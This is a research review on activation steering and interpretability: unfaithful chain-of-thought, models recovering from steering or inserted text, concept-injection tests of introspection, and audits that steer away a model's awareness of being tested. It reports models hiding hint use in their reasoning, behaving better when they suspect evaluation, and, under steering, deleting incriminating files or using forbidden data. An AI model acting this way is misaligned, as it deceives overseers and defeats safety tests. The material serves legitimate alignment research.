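Ordinary questions can produce unfaithful reasoning too. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models were systematically biased towards "yes" or "no" and wrote reasoning to justify those answers. The rate of unfaithful answers to such pairs was 16.3% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek R1.

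*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) concludes that reasoning about safety decisions in four models mostly justified a choice that could already be read from early activations. Part of the evidence is that reasoning didn't consistently make the models better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. This is weak evidence that the reasoning only justified the choice, because reasoning that makes a model comply or refuse more often has affected its decisions, even if it hasn't improved them.

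Each study counts something different, so subtracting these rates from the steering results would not show how much unfaithfulness steering adds. Researchers could test this directly by classifying the faults in the wrong answers that Cox and colleagues' models gave without steering and comparing them with the faults in the steered replies. If confabulation were equally common in both, steering would be causing wrong answers without making the reasoning behind them less faithful than it is in unsteered wrong answers.

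### Steering towards faithfulness

Steering might make reasoning more faithful as well as less faithful. Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026), in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, found directions associated with faithful reasoning and reported that steering along them made models disclose more. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (July 2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how widely such steering works. They gave three models questions with hints towards a wrong answer and built steering vectors by contrasting reasoning that mentioned the hint with reasoning that didn't.

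Steering reliably increased mentions of the hint only in the largest model, Gemma 3 12B. The increase was largest on MMLU, where mentions rose from 62% to 89% of replies, compared with increases of 10 points on BIG-Bench Hard and about 7 on GPQA. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5-9B, the overall change was close to zero. Size may not explain the difference between models, since Qwen comes from a different family and the team steered at different layers in different settings.

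Steering can change many replies in both directions even when the net change is small. When Gemma 3 12B answered GPQA questions with a hint from a Stanford professor, steering made 22% of replies start mentioning the hint and 16% stop mentioning it. Occhipinti and colleagues calculated recovery only for replies that were unfaithful before steering and reported losses among the others separately, so their headline recovery of up to 46% is not comparable with these results.

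Where steering did work, a vector built from one type of hint worked about as well on the others. So did a vector built to make the model consider "the hints in the problem" without naming any. This suggests that the vectors captured a general tendency to discuss hints.

Steering could also have increased mentions by making the model attend more to the hint and follow it more often. On MMLU, however, the share of replies in which Gemma 3 12B chose the hinted answer rose only from 32% to 35%. Among those replies, the share that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. The test had roughly 150 questions, so this was a drop from about 15 replies to two or three. Accuracy on the same test fell by seven points, and across the GPQA tests slightly more of the reasoning became repetitive or incoherent.

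A model can mention a hint more often without reasoning more faithfully. After steering, the model mentioned the professor in 89% of MMLU replies but chose the professor's answer in 35%. Many of the mentions must therefore come from replies that didn't adopt the hinted answer. In some of these, the model may have considered the hint and rejected it, while in others it may describe a role the hint never had. Telling them apart would require removing the hint and checking whether the answer or the rest of the reasoning changed.

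## Experiments on recovery from steering and inserted text

When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered tool-calling models, the models usually wrote reasoning that fitted the steered decision. Sometimes a model instead departs from what it would otherwise have written, stops, and returns to it, even though the steering is still on. The model may have kept an aim it had before the intervention. But the user's question is still in the context, so the model may be responding to it again. Or it may have learned in training that phrases like "wait, that's not right" tend to follow bad text.

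### Restarts under irrelevant steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or organize a closet, while steering them towards something unrelated. They steered every token of a reply with one SAE latent, picked at random after excluding latents that the question would normally activate and latents with abstract labels.

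A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each reply into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for relevance. For each latent, the team set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged about 30. They call recovery from irrelevant steering "endogenous steering resistance" and measure it by how often a model restarts and then scores higher.

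In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, from optics.

With steering on, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 replies. In about half of those, or 3.8% of all replies, the last attempt scored higher than the first. The other models, a smaller Llama and three Gemma 2 models, restarted in at most 1.2% of replies and improved in fewer than 1%. With steering off, no model restarted in any of 7,892 replies.

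The unsteered replies show that restarting isn't routine on these questions. But they averaged 91 out of 100, so they contained little to correct, and they don't establish whether restarting requires steering or whether bad text alone can cause it. The success rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any increase in score counted as an improvement, and a second attempt can hardly score lower than a first attempt that was close to zero.

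Restarts don't require steering with SAE latents. When steered with vectors computed from random Wikipedia article titles, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in ten of 278 replies (3.6%). It is less clear whether restarts depend on model size, because the team steered the models at different depths. They steered Llama-3.3-70B 41% of the way through its layers, but the smaller Llama and two of the Gemma models about 60% of the way through, which left fewer later layers to respond to the steering. They chose the earlier layer for the large model partly because its restarts were easier to interpret.

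In a separate sweep of steering strengths, restarts were most common just below the calibrated strength, where steering derailed replies without garbling them. The exact peak is uncertain because each strength had only about 226 replies, and the highest rate of successful restarts was 1.0%, or roughly two replies.

The software also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 throughout. In its usual form, this divides the positive logits of tokens already in the text by 1.1. A logit of 20 falls to 18.2, which cuts the token's odds by a factor of about six. As a steered model uses more words about body positions, the penalty pushes it towards other words. The penalty evidently doesn't cause restarts by itself, because the unsteered replies had none. But McKenzie and colleagues report no steered run without it, so some of the recovery may come from the penalty rather than the model.

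### What triggers a restart

To test whether off-topic text is enough to cause a restart, the team took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies and prefilled them into Llama-3.3-70B with steering off. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on prefill length, and about 95% of these restarts improved the score. With steering on and no prefill, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases on the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the score.

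The model can restart even when there is no steering vector to detect, and continued steering seems to make recovery harder. The size of the difference is uncertain. According to the paper, the prefilled text came from replies in which the model later recovered, so it may be unusually easy to recover from. The team also kept only approximate totals for the steered comparison.

Even a small model can recover from damaged text without training in self-correction. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a network with 4 million parameters on intact arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers. The network predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the numbers were wrong. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it could tolerate 90% corruption. The intact numbers still indicated the pattern,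 much as the user's question still indicates the topic when a reply goes off topic.

### Staying on topic afterwards

A restart puts relevant text into the context, which makes further relevant text more likely. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure how much of the later quality this explains, using 447 recoveries by Llama-3.3-70B. Steered text with no prefix scored 8.7 for relevance. When they prefilled a relevant passage of the same length as the text after the original restart and let the model continue under steering, the continuation scored 30.4. The model's original text after restarting scored 54.5. The relevant prefix therefore raised the score by 21.8 points and the natural recovery raised it by 45.8, so ordinary conditioning on recent text seems to explain about half of the improvement.

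The other half may be partly an effect of selection. The team defined these episodes as ones in which the later attempt scored higher than the first, which excluded failed recoveries. It did not select the continuations from the matched prefix this way. Suppose half of all restarts lead to text scoring 55 and the rest to text scoring 5. The average is 30, the same as for the matched prefix, but keeping only the successes would give 55. A fairer comparison would generate new steered continuations from just after the restart phrase in both failed and successful episodes.

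### The latents behind the phrases

The team also looked for latents involved in restarting. They shuffled replies among the questions and picked 26 latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. Zeroing all 26 during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts scored about the same with or without the zeroing. Zeroing random latents with similar activity didn't reduce restarts, so the effect is specific to the chosen set.

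These results don't identify a part of the model that checks whether it is on topic. Removing the 26 latents left three quarters of the restarts, and about half of those latents were no more active on mismatched replies than on matched ones. Several have labels that suggest the language of correction, such as hesitation markers and expressions of dismay, so removing them may have made restart phrases less likely without affecting anything that recognizes an error.

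The latents were 4.4 times as active in off-topic text before a restart as in replies that were on topic from the beginning. Off-topic text might activate them whether or not a restart follows, so a better comparison would be with off-topic replies that never recovered.

The paper reports that removing latents cut successful restarts by 30% to 45% on 20 new questions. But its figures for removing all 26 latents show a smaller drop, from 5.0% to 3.8% of about 240 replies, or from twelve to nine. Removing either of two subsets appeared to reduce successful restarts more than removing the whole set, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

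Restart phrases can also become more common without recovery becoming more reliable. When the team told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of replies, but still only about half of them improved the score. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented replies that went off topic and then corrected themselves, training only on the corrections. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the success rate stayed flat, even though the examples included good answers to the same 38 questions. Training while the steering was on might have produced better recoveries, but the team didn't try that.

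### Recovery without a restart

Counting restarts misses cases where a model returns to the topic without announcing it, so the smaller models may recover more often than their restart rates suggest. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual improvement, but it was unreliable. A person also rated 40 of the replies, and those that the judge scored at least 8 out of 10 for recovery got an average of only 3.3 from the person. Some of them had never gone off topic.

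*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about whether models can report injected concepts, but it also tracks an added vector through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that rarely restarted. The change along the vector's direction shrank from layer to layer, and the activations became more similar to unsteered ones. The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, which would increase the similarity by itself but wouldn't shrink the change along the vector, so later layers must have written something that opposed it. The vector could still have affected the reply through changes in other directions.

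*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports a similar correction in diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly refining many positions at once. After steering at an early layer, a probe's reading had almost returned to normal by the last layers, though steering towards extreme values left a lasting difference. A model can therefore cancel much of an intervention within a single step, before any odd text appears.

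### Compensation for disabled parts

Researchers had already seen networks compensate for disabled parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with outputs from unrelated prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the model's original answer, partly making up for the loss. This happened even though the model had not been trained with parts randomly switched off, which would have encouraged backups to develop.

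*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains some of this behaviour in the small model GPT-2. Certain attention heads copy a name from the prompt to the output, while two others make whatever the model is about to copy less likely. When researchers removed the copying heads, the other two had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the model's compensation for the removal.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that several model families compensate for a removed attention head on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from rescaling, because removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, and the normalization before the output then scales up everything that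 is left.

This left open whether backups switch on after a component is removed or were active all along. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows why the early experiments could easily miss them. In GPT-2, eight known backup heads seemed unimportant while the main heads were working. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one separated the backups from the rest with an AUC of only 0.60. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94.

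Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to judge statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The team moved these neurons along a scale λ, from 1 (their normal value) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement). At each point they measured the contribution E_r of some later component r to the verdict, and they fitted a straight line:

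E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3, the component opposes the verdict by 2 in the normal model and supports it by 1 when the signal is gone. Its contribution follows the same line as the signal falls, although the change of sign makes it look like a backup that has switched on. A true emergency backup's contribution would stay constant until the signal fell below some level.

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Those test points lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might fit as well. The experiment also covers only one kind of question with a one-word answer. Still, it is good evidence that some apparent repair comes from components that were already counteracting a signal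 and stop doing so when that signal is removed.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates repair due to released suppression from repair due to a backup response by other parts of the network. When ten heads of GPT-2 XL were disabled, the backup response supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. This is compatible with the result from Ahmad and colleagues, because a single deletion can't show whether a component switches on or always responds in proportion.

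A component that opposes a signal in proportion to its strength would also oppose a steering vector that amplifies the signal. This could explain silent recovery without a goal or recognition of interference. But Ahmad and colleagues tested the proportional relationship only up to the signal's normal strength, and found that responses levelled off when they pushed the signal far past the opposite value. The relationship may therefore not hold under strong steering.

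### Resistance to inserted opinions

With inserted text, the interference ends before the model continues. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked each model 1,527 questions about low-stakes choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, with seven wordings of each question. They kept the questions that the model answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

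They then inserted an argument for the option the model disliked into its reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. Insertions into the reasoning or the start of the answer broke off mid-sentence. After a complete reply, the user asked for a final choice. They counted a model as resisting if its final position differed from the inserted one, even if it only hedged. To measure detection separately, they asked the model afterwards whether someone else had inserted any of its earlier text, and allowed only a one-line answer without reasoning.

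With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted 48.6% of the time, and its balanced detection accuracy was 67.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: how often the model flags inserted text, and how often it accepts text that is its own. Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms, so it must have flagged about 35% of the insertions. It often did one without the other:

| Where the text was inserted | Resisted but didn't flag it | Flagged it but didn't resist |
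|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 25% | 11% |
| Opening of the answer | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier reply | 28% | 4% |

Detection and resistance had a correlation of only 0.08 across eight models, the three kinds of insertion, and arguments for and against the preferred option. This correlation compares average rates, and the two can be more closely related in individual replies. The figures for inserted reasoning imply that Opus 4.5 resisted about two thirds of the insertions it flagged and fewer than 40% of those it didn't. Flagging may partly result from resisting, since the question about authorship came last and a model that had just reversed itself could treat the contradiction as a clue.

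Detection depended heavily on the style of the inserted text. When another model rephrased the text, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 5 to 23 in three Claude models, while resistance hardly changed. When the insertions imitated five of Opus 4.5's own replies, its detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and from 35% to zero for answer openings, while resistance fell by less.

In longer explanations, Opus 4.5 nearly always justified flagging inserted reasoning by pointing to its structure, chiefly the visible tag that opens a block of reasoning. The tag can't be the only clue, because the untouched replies that the paper prints for this condition also contain it, and the model flagged none of its untouched replies in the main test. With more elaborate instructions, Opus 4.5 detected up to 95% of the inserted reasoning, rather than 35%.

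Resistance rose steeply with the strength of Opus 4.5's original preference, measured by how many of seven wordings had led it to choose the same option, while detection stayed about the same. On 331 questions about ethics and the model's own aims, such as whether it wants more power, resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while detection accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. Even when Opus 4.5 objected openly, it almost never said that someone else had written the text, and instead treated the insertion as its own mistake or as a leading question.

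A judge model found that 40% of the replies in which Opus 4.5 resisted did not acknowledge the inserted position, and only 5% contained an abrupt break such as "wait". More often the model changed direction with a word like "actually". For example, one insertion praised colour-coded folders and stopped mid-sentence after saying that they engage the brain in ways that text labels "simply". The model continued with "cannot match. Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". Counting only explicit restarts would miss many such reversals.

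### A persisting goal, the prompt or a learned phrase

A stable disposition, applied again to the same question, is enough to explain most of these results, so a return to the original answer doesn't show that the model kept a goal during the interference. The question about games is still in the context, and the same weights that made indie games a likely answer before will tend to do so again. The question about probability also stays in the prompt during the steered replies. A stable disposition also explains why models resist more when their original preference was more consistent.

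Learned phrases explain less. They can account for how often a model announces a restart, and the fine-tuned Llama learned to make the announcement without getting any better at recovering. But they don't explain how a model produces the answer that follows, or why it resisted some insertions by simply writing its usual choice.

A test for a persisting goal would have to remove the model's access to the question. An experimenter could insert off-topic text, block the model's attention to the original question, and check whether the reply still returned to the question's topic. If it did, the activations at later positions must have kept the topic. This would not establish a goal, since those activations might store the topic without helping to bring the reply back to it. In both studies, the prompt also states the task openly, so neither tests whether a hidden intention could survive without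 that help.

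## Experiments that ask a model whether it was steered

A model that returns to its topic after being steered may or may not have detected the steering. Researchers can ask it, and they can check its answer because they know whether they steered it.

### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, calls this method concept injection. He computed vectors for 50 words. To get the vector for "dust", he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the reply.

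A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injection before writing the concept's name, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that keeps mentioning dust could infer from its own text that someone had steered it towards dust.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, a layer two thirds of the way through the network and a strength of 2. A strength of 4 worked about as well. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one, so their false alarm rate is probably below 3%.

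At low strengths, the model usually reported nothing unusual. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply, and the vector for "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In between, the model sometimes denied detecting a thought while the vector still influenced its wording, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Random vectors were much harder to detect. Even when they had the same length as a concept vector at strength 8, they led to a report in only 9 of 100 trials, so detection can't depend only on the vector's length.

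When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, the model answered yes in 42% of steered replies and 20% of unsteered ones. Only 2 of the 50 steered replies suggested that the model had recognized the injected concept.

### The forced word

In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether a model checks its output against its earlier internal state. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that, and it usually said the word was an accident.

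He then repeated the conversation with the vector for "bread" added at the tokens of the original sentence, before the forced answer. Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. A vector for another word did not have this effect, and neither did the "bread" vector when he added it only at the later question.

The visible text was the same in every version, so the model must have used activations from before the forced answer to judge the word. Lindsey describes these activations as a record of what the model intended to say, but they also reflect how it interpreted the sentence. If the vector made the sentence seem partly about bread, the model could conclude that "bread" was a natural response without using any stored plan. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but a model can copy words correctly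 while misinterpreting what they are about.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a similar effect with activations from real prompts. The experimenters let a model answer an open-ended prompt, then replaced its stored activations for the user's message with those from a prompt that called for a specific topic, such as haggis. The model tended to say that someone had prefilled the answer it had written. When an answer really had been prefilled, swapping in activations that matched it made the model less likely to say so. This is stronger evidence that models compare a reply with earlier activations, but those activations also encode what the user asked for, so the model may be comparing its reply with the request rather than with an intention.

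### Detecting an injection without naming it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the concept injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. "Apple" made up 75% of its 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

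Several changes to the experiment affected naming much more than detection. When the injected word appeared earlier in the conversation, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6% to 24% at one layer, while detection rose by at most 11 points at any layer. Switching the vector off before the reply began hardly changed detection, but at later layers it made the model mention the correct concept much less often. Wrong names also appeared earlier in replies than correct ones.

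Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. They also conclude that continued steering pushes some guesses towards the right word. If so, Lindsey's success rate probably undercounts detection, because a success required the model to name the right word. The correct names would also be partly an ordinary effect of steering.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found an extreme case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text. The model reported an injection in 61% of trials with a concept injection, 9% with a random injection and 0% with no injection. But it named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% when the experimenters steered it without asking about injected thoughts.

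### How a model detects an unusual state

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects steering. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what a feed-forward step computes, and found two kinds of feature. "Gates" in later layers promote the answer "no" by default. "Evidence carriers" in earlier layers each respond to steering in a particular direction and suppress the gates.

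A simplified example shows why this takes many features. Suppose a vector can push the activation by x in either direction. One carrier responds to positive pushes and another to negative ones, and both subtract from a gate whose normal activity is 10:

gate = 10 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = 10 − |x|

The gate weakens whichever direction the steering vector pushes, and a single linear feature could not produce this effect. A real model has thousands of dimensions. Macar and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of candidate carriers, and removing a few of them made little difference.

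The gates mattered much more. When the team reset the most important ones to their normal activity while the vector was on, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' activity from steered runs into runs without a vector made the model report an injection in up to 25% of them. Gemma's detection rate also varied by concept, from 97% for "trees" to zero for "monuments".

The default answer of "no" seems to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, false alarms dropped to nearly zero only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. The default may partly reflect a learned reluctance to claim inner states. When the team removed the direction associated with refusal from the trained Gemma, detection rose from 11% to 64% and false alarms rose from zero to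 7%.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, also found gates, but in attention heads. This differs from Macar and colleagues' finding that attention hardly mattered. The tasks may explain the difference. Zou and colleagues injected the vector at a single earlier token, so the model needed attention to carry the information to the point where it answered. In the Gemma experiments, the vector was also present where the model answered.

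### A signal that fades before the answer

A model that answers "no" by default could detect steering without its replies showing it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for such hidden detection in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They steered the model only while it processed the fixed text of a conversation's first turn. They then switched the vector off and asked whether there had been an injection, so the model could rely only on the stored activations. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so sampled replies would almost always have been "no".

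They then used the logit lens, which takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that normally produces the final logits. This gives roughly what the model would write if the network ended there. The readings for steered and unsteered runs began to differ at about layer 48 of 64. The gap was widest around layer 60, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%. The gap shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

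This is direct evidence that a model can carry information it doesn't express. An observer could tell the two runs apart from the reading at layer 60, but almost never from the answers alone. Both runs had the same text and differed only in the earlier vector. The reading and the final answer also came from the same pass through the network, so a new prompt or a second attempt can't explain the difference between them.

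The logit lens can mislead, because intermediate layers may not use the same format as the last one. But the signal also reached the output under some prompts. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. The document lowered accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B, so its effect varies by model.

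Lederman and Mahowald found the same fading in their two larger models. They examined only trials in which the model coherently denied an injection. In middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in unsteered runs, and it fell again in late layers. Injection lowered the ratio on unrelated questions, so a general shift towards "yes" doesn't explain the increase in middle layers.

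The information need not be a belief that someone has steered the model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could also recover, well above chance, which of nine concepts they had injected, but Lederman and Mahowald point out that the vector's lasting effect alone could explain this.

### Whether steering just makes "yes" more likely

The main objection to concept injection is that the vector may push the model towards answering "yes" to any question, and could also push it to name the concept. The result would look like Lindsey's successes even if the model had detected nothing. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* raises the general concern that an intervention may produce an accurate report through a process that doesn't involve the state being reported.

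Hahami and colleagues tested the objection in Llama 3.1 8B by measuring the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". After they adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", the model seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97% accuracy. They then repeated the same injections while asking unrelated questions, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?". The logit difference rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the unrelated ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same result in this model, and the blog post *Introspection or confusion?* reports it in Mistral 22B.

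Lindsey had anticipated the problem. He injected the vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions, and the model did not say yes more often. However, *Introspection or entropy?*, a post covering 14 open models, argues that experimenters should compare logits instead of answers. The reason is that the same shift has a very different effect on a confident answer and an uncertain one. Suppose an injection raises the gap by 3 on every question:

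| | Gap before | "Yes" before | Gap after | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain "no" | −2 | 12% | 1 | 73% |
| Confident "no" | −10 | 0.005% | −7 | 0.09% |

If the model's answer to the detection question is uncertain but its answers to the control questions are confident, the controls will seem to rule out a bias even if it affects all the questions equally.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured how injection changed the model's answers to control questions. On plain factual questions, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. On questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed by up to 26 points, and under several prompts it changed more than on the question about injections. The largest change overall, 39 points, was on the injection question.

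Lederman and Mahowald used controls that resembled the injection question more closely. At one of the best settings, steered Qwen said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself, so its reports at those layers are not evidence of detection. At the best layers, it reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of the false claims.

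Tasks that don't call for a "yes" avoid the problem. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one. It was right up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%). It could also tell which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (chance is 50%). Both abilities disappeared when the vector was injected in later layers. Zou and colleagues had three models choose between ten positions and "none". Average accuracy on injected trials was 44% to 66%, although the team had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was below chance.

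The objection therefore explains the yes-or-no result in Llama 3.1 8B and part of the result in larger models. It doesn't explain the ability to locate an injection, which Llama 3.1 8B also has.

### What a model detects

A model can locate a disturbance without recognizing it as steering. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection, in which models were told in the prompt that they were obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. Even when they could answer instead that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model was about as accurate when it was wrongly told in the prompt that the researchers had retrained it. These reports seem to reflect a general sense that something is unusual.

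Even a model that reliably detects steering may not resist it. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), fine-tuning taught models to detect up to 95.5% of injections of new concepts, with no false alarms. On a set of factual questions, the trained models were 4 to 25 points more susceptible to steering than before. They also complied with harmful requests more often without steering, so the fine-tuning may have damaged them more generally. Detection didn't ensure resistance in Claude Opus 4.5 either, which often flagged inserted text and still went along with it.

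To resist steering intentionally, a model would have to use the detection signal to change what it does next. Researchers could test for this by steering a model off topic, resetting the gates that Macar and colleagues found, and counting how often it still recovers. If it recovered just as often, its recovery would not depend on those gates. If it recovered less often, researchers would still have to show that the reset hadn't simply made the model less likely to write "wait".

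## Audits that steer away the belief of being tested

Models can also recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This makes safety tests harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

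Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the same difficulty. In scenarios run by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of the model mentioned being evaluated 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research found that the model deceived less often than other models, but couldn't rule out that this was partly because it recognized the tests.

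Auditors can make the tests more realistic, or they can keep the same tests and steer the model away from its internal representation of being tested. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on that representation.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Anthropic assembled 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. One was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". Another contrasted an assistant undergoing testing with one having an ordinary conversation. The researchers then steered against each vector at every token, tuning the strengths by hand and discarding transcripts garbled by strong steering.

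The main test was a set of 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said in more than 80% of its replies that it was being tested, and it never took a misaligned action. Every vector made such statements significantly less common. Some also produced misaligned actions, usually at a rate between 0% and 5%, and at most 8% to 9%. Steering with ten random SAE latents reduced the statements less and produced no misaligned actions.

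Picking the best of 14 vectors can't explain a rate of 8%. If the true rate were 1%, eight or more misaligned actions would occur by chance in only about one in 100,000 sets of 100 replies. The control is weaker for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because Anthropic matched the random latents' lengths to those of the other SAE latents but did not standardize the four vectors' lengths.

In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. When Anthropic steered against the testing-versus-conversation vector, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a hint that unstated awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also didn't deliberate about the deletion, which is unusual for misconduct in these scenarios. The steering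 may therefore just have weakened its reasoning.

Steering raised misaligned actions from zero to one or a few across 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and produced none on a test about financial crimes. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, steering against "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of concerning behaviour by more than steering with random latents did. In one conversation, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "DO NOT USE" while writing that this violated the policy. Such cases may have another explanation, because a model that is less alert to suspicious content may also be less wary of a bad instruction from a real user.

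Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 did without it. The unsteered Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the 100 scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains only part of the newer model's improvement. This conclusion depends on how completely the vectors removed that awareness, which the audit could not measure.

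### Models with a known answer

Nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would act if it took these scenarios to be real, so the audit had no correct result to compare with. In a 2026 ICLR paper, Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda built a test that did have one. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), Hua's team trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering the model towards believing it was deployed reduced the type hints. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) adds that this worked even when the prompt still contained a sign of evaluation.

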